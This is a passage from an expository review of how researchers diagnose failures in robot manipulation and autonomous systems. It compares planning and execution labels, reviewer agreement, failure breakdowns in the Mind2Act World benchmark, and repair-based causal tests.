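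Before changing anything, engineers should check that the simulator reproduces the original crash. With the recorded commands and brakes at 60%, it should produce an impact at about 8.7 m/s. If it produces one at 5 m/s, the model is missing something, and its predictions for other policies are unreliable. Other road users may react differently when the car brakes earlier, so one replay in traffic is rarely enough.

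### Planning and execution labels

Robotics researchers usually diagnose failures by watching recordings and classifying each failure as a planning or execution error. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning error as dividing a task into steps incorrectly, and an execution error as failing to carry out a step. For example, a robot makes a planning error if it skips a step and an execution error if it reaches for the right object but misses.

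The Guardian model uses images and text to check for both kinds of error. It checks whether a proposed plan is correct, or compares images from before and after a step to check whether the robot completed it. Pacaud and colleagues trained it on nearly 31,000 examples, including failures they made by altering successful runs. On three sets of real-world examples, its execution checks were correct 86%, 77% and 85% of the time. Two of the sets also included plans, and its plan checks were correct 70% and 89% of the time, but the 70% comes from only 30 examples.

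These judgments can help a robot recover. In simulation, adding Guardian to a robot program raised average success on ten tasks from 45% to 54%, because the robot could replan or try again. But Guardian does not test what physically caused a failure. The researchers made many of its real-robot training examples by keeping the pictures of a successful run and changing the written instruction so that the two no longer matched. These examples count as execution failures even though the arm had carried out its original step correctly.

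Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use similar definitions in *WorldFailBench* and add a third label, "indeterminate", for failures whose main type they cannot identify reliably, for instance because something blocks the camera's view at the decisive moment. Two experts labelled the type and stage of every failure and agreed 92% of the time, and a third expert settled the disagreements. The researchers state that the labels describe observable behaviour but do not establish what caused it inside the policy.

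The researchers used the labels to test world models, which here are networks that generate the video a robot would see after each action. Engineers might want to use these models for counterfactual replay, so a policy should fail in the same way in the model as in the original environment. The seven world models mispredicted the frequencies of planning and execution failures by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6 points when they reran the original simulator.

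A world model can also show a policy failing at a different step from the one where it actually fails. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of runs and at the next placement in 16%. In one world model, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would have worked on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping the smallest one.

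### How far reviewers agree

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined robots that move around a simulated kitchen and handle objects. The system attempted 20 tasks five times each and failed in 81 of the 100 runs. The researchers attributed each failure to the earliest uncorrected error that prevented the robot from finishing. For example, if the robot missed an object but picked it up on a second attempt, the miss did not count.

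Of the failures, 21.0% were attributed to task planning, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 53.1% to handling objects. An AI coding agent suggested labels, and human reviewers checked them against the video and the recorded states of the robot and objects.

To measure agreement, three reviewers independently labelled 30 of the failures. All three agreed on 26. The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give. If two of the three reviewers agreed on each of the other four failures, the average agreement between pairs was 91%. With this mix of labels, chance alone would produce about 37.5%, so

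κ = (0.911 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) ≈ 0.86.

In a second sample with 11 narrower labels, such as an unstable grasp or a badly turned base, all the reviewers agreed on 24 of 30 failures, with a kappa of 0.79. Most disagreements were between closely related execution errors.

Agreement was lower in the study by Domae and colleagues, in which three researchers judged where most of the work remained in fitting a shared model to a new robot. Their kappa was 0.33. Wang and colleagues had a more definite question, a written rule and a full record of each run. Even so, their kappa measures only whether people apply the rule in the same way. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all blame a poor grasp and overlook a weak motor.

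The rule also leaves out later errors. If a car loses a brake command and the controller fails to resend it, the earliest uncorrected error is the lost command. Engineers following the rule would look at the communication link, although a controller that repeated the command might have prevented the crash. Domae and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a model correctly predicts how an object should move but the gripper slips. They put the primary failure in execution and suggest, as a possible secondary cause, that the model did not account for how the new gripper makes contact.

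### The largest group of failures

The largest set of diagnosed failures comes from Mind2Act World, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues published in November 2026 in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*. It has 30 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten mainly test memory and reasoning, ten test precise and timely movement, and ten require both. Each task has three levels of difficulty and two kinds of scene, one plain and one with added clutter and different lighting.

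The researchers tested nine systems in 56,700 runs and diagnosed every failed run of three of them. G0.5 turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. InternW0 does the same but also predicts how the scene will change. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that calls ready-made motion tools.

Each failure was labelled by its first unrecoverable error. Fixed rules applied to the simulator's records labelled 22% to 38% of the failures. A language model labelled the rest from video and the action history, and people decided the cases it marked as uncertain.

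| System | Failed runs | Physical execution | Perception or reasoning | Not checking or using outcomes | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | 8,470 | 41.4% | 27.7% | 6.1% | 24.8% |
| InternW0 | 8,220 | 37.2% | 32.8% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 589 | 55.3% | 30.4% | 7.1% | 7.2% |

Physical execution failures were the largest group for all three systems. This result is most certain for GPT-6 Astra, where they would still be the largest group if every unassigned failure belonged to perception or reasoning. The other two systems have enough unassigned failures that a different group could be the largest.

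The method of diagnosis also affects the result. Among the failures that the fixed rules settled, perception and reasoning led for both G0.5 (44.9% against 31.8%) and InternW0 (53.0% against 23.4%). Huang and colleagues explain that a forgotten item is easier to identify from the records than a motor fault is from video. An engineer who counted only the easily diagnosed failures would have drawn the opposite conclusion about where these systems fail most.

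### Why these figures do not measure implementation errors

An "execution failure" in these studies is often a clumsy movement that a learned policy selected. If the policy sends the gripper 2 cm to the left of a cup and the motors take it exactly there, the miss is a policy error. As with other layered controllers, it is an implementation error only relative to a separate planner that gave the policy a sound instruction.

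The mismatch is clearest for timing. Huang and colleagues count a correct action that comes too early or too late as an execution failure. By that rule, the late braking in case A would be an execution failure, even though the brakes worked and the error was in the policy. Guardian's categories overlap in another way, since handling the wrong object is a planning error if the mistake was already in the written plan and an execution error if it was not.

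In Mind2Act World, a scripted controller with access to the simulator's internal state completed every task at every level, so the simulated arms were capable of the work. Better commands therefore existed, and many of the execution failures are probably policy errors. But the scripted controller had information that the tested systems lacked, so its success does not prove that they could have avoided each failure using the camera images alone. Some slips may also be implementation errors, in which a sound grasp did not hold.

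The benchmark also leaves out late commands caused by slow computation, because the simulation pauses while a model computes. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 9.2 seconds per request on the movement tasks, while the hardest version of one task allows 2.6 seconds to press a lit button. On a real robot, many of the model's successes on timed tasks could become failures.

To count implementation errors, researchers would need to compare the commands sent to each joint with the joint's measured movement. If the joints followed their commands and the gripper still missed the cup, the commands were wrong. If the commands would have brought the gripper to the cup but a joint stopped short, the fault was in the arm.

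### Testing a diagnosis by making the repair

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are "not a causal test". Wang and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They left their robot's learned policy unchanged, added four kinds of help in turn, and ran each version from the same starting states. The table shows how many failures became successes after each addition, grouped by their original label.

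| Added help | Failures that became successes | Planning | Navigation or base position | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans drawn from demonstration videos | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory of earlier images | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Correction of the base position | 15 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Correction of the gripper position | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

In 29 of the 40 cases, the label matched the problem the addition was meant to solve. This supports the labels, though each addition also turned two to four successes into failures. Only correcting the base position had an effect too large to explain by chance. Together, the additions raised the success rate from 19% to 47%.

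The last row also shows that at least some of those ten failures were policy errors. The researchers labelled nine of them as problems in handling objects, which sounds like a hardware matter, but software that moved the gripper to a better position turned them into successes without any repair to the arm.

After the changes, the share of failures attributed to handling objects rose from 53% to 89%, although the learned policy was the same. The share rose partly because the robot now got further into its tasks. Of the 38 runs that had first failed in planning or navigation, 12 now failed later, while handling an object. A component's share of the failures therefore depends partly on how often earlier errors end the run before that component can fail.

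Huang and colleagues plan a similar test. In one version, they will give the system the information that it would otherwise have to remember or infer. In another, they will let it call scripted movements that are known to work. The improvement from the first change will measure how much poor memory or inference contributes to the failures, and the improvement from the second will measure how much poor control of movement does. Neither change will measure the effect of a worn motor. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the same task on a real robot before and after replacing the part.
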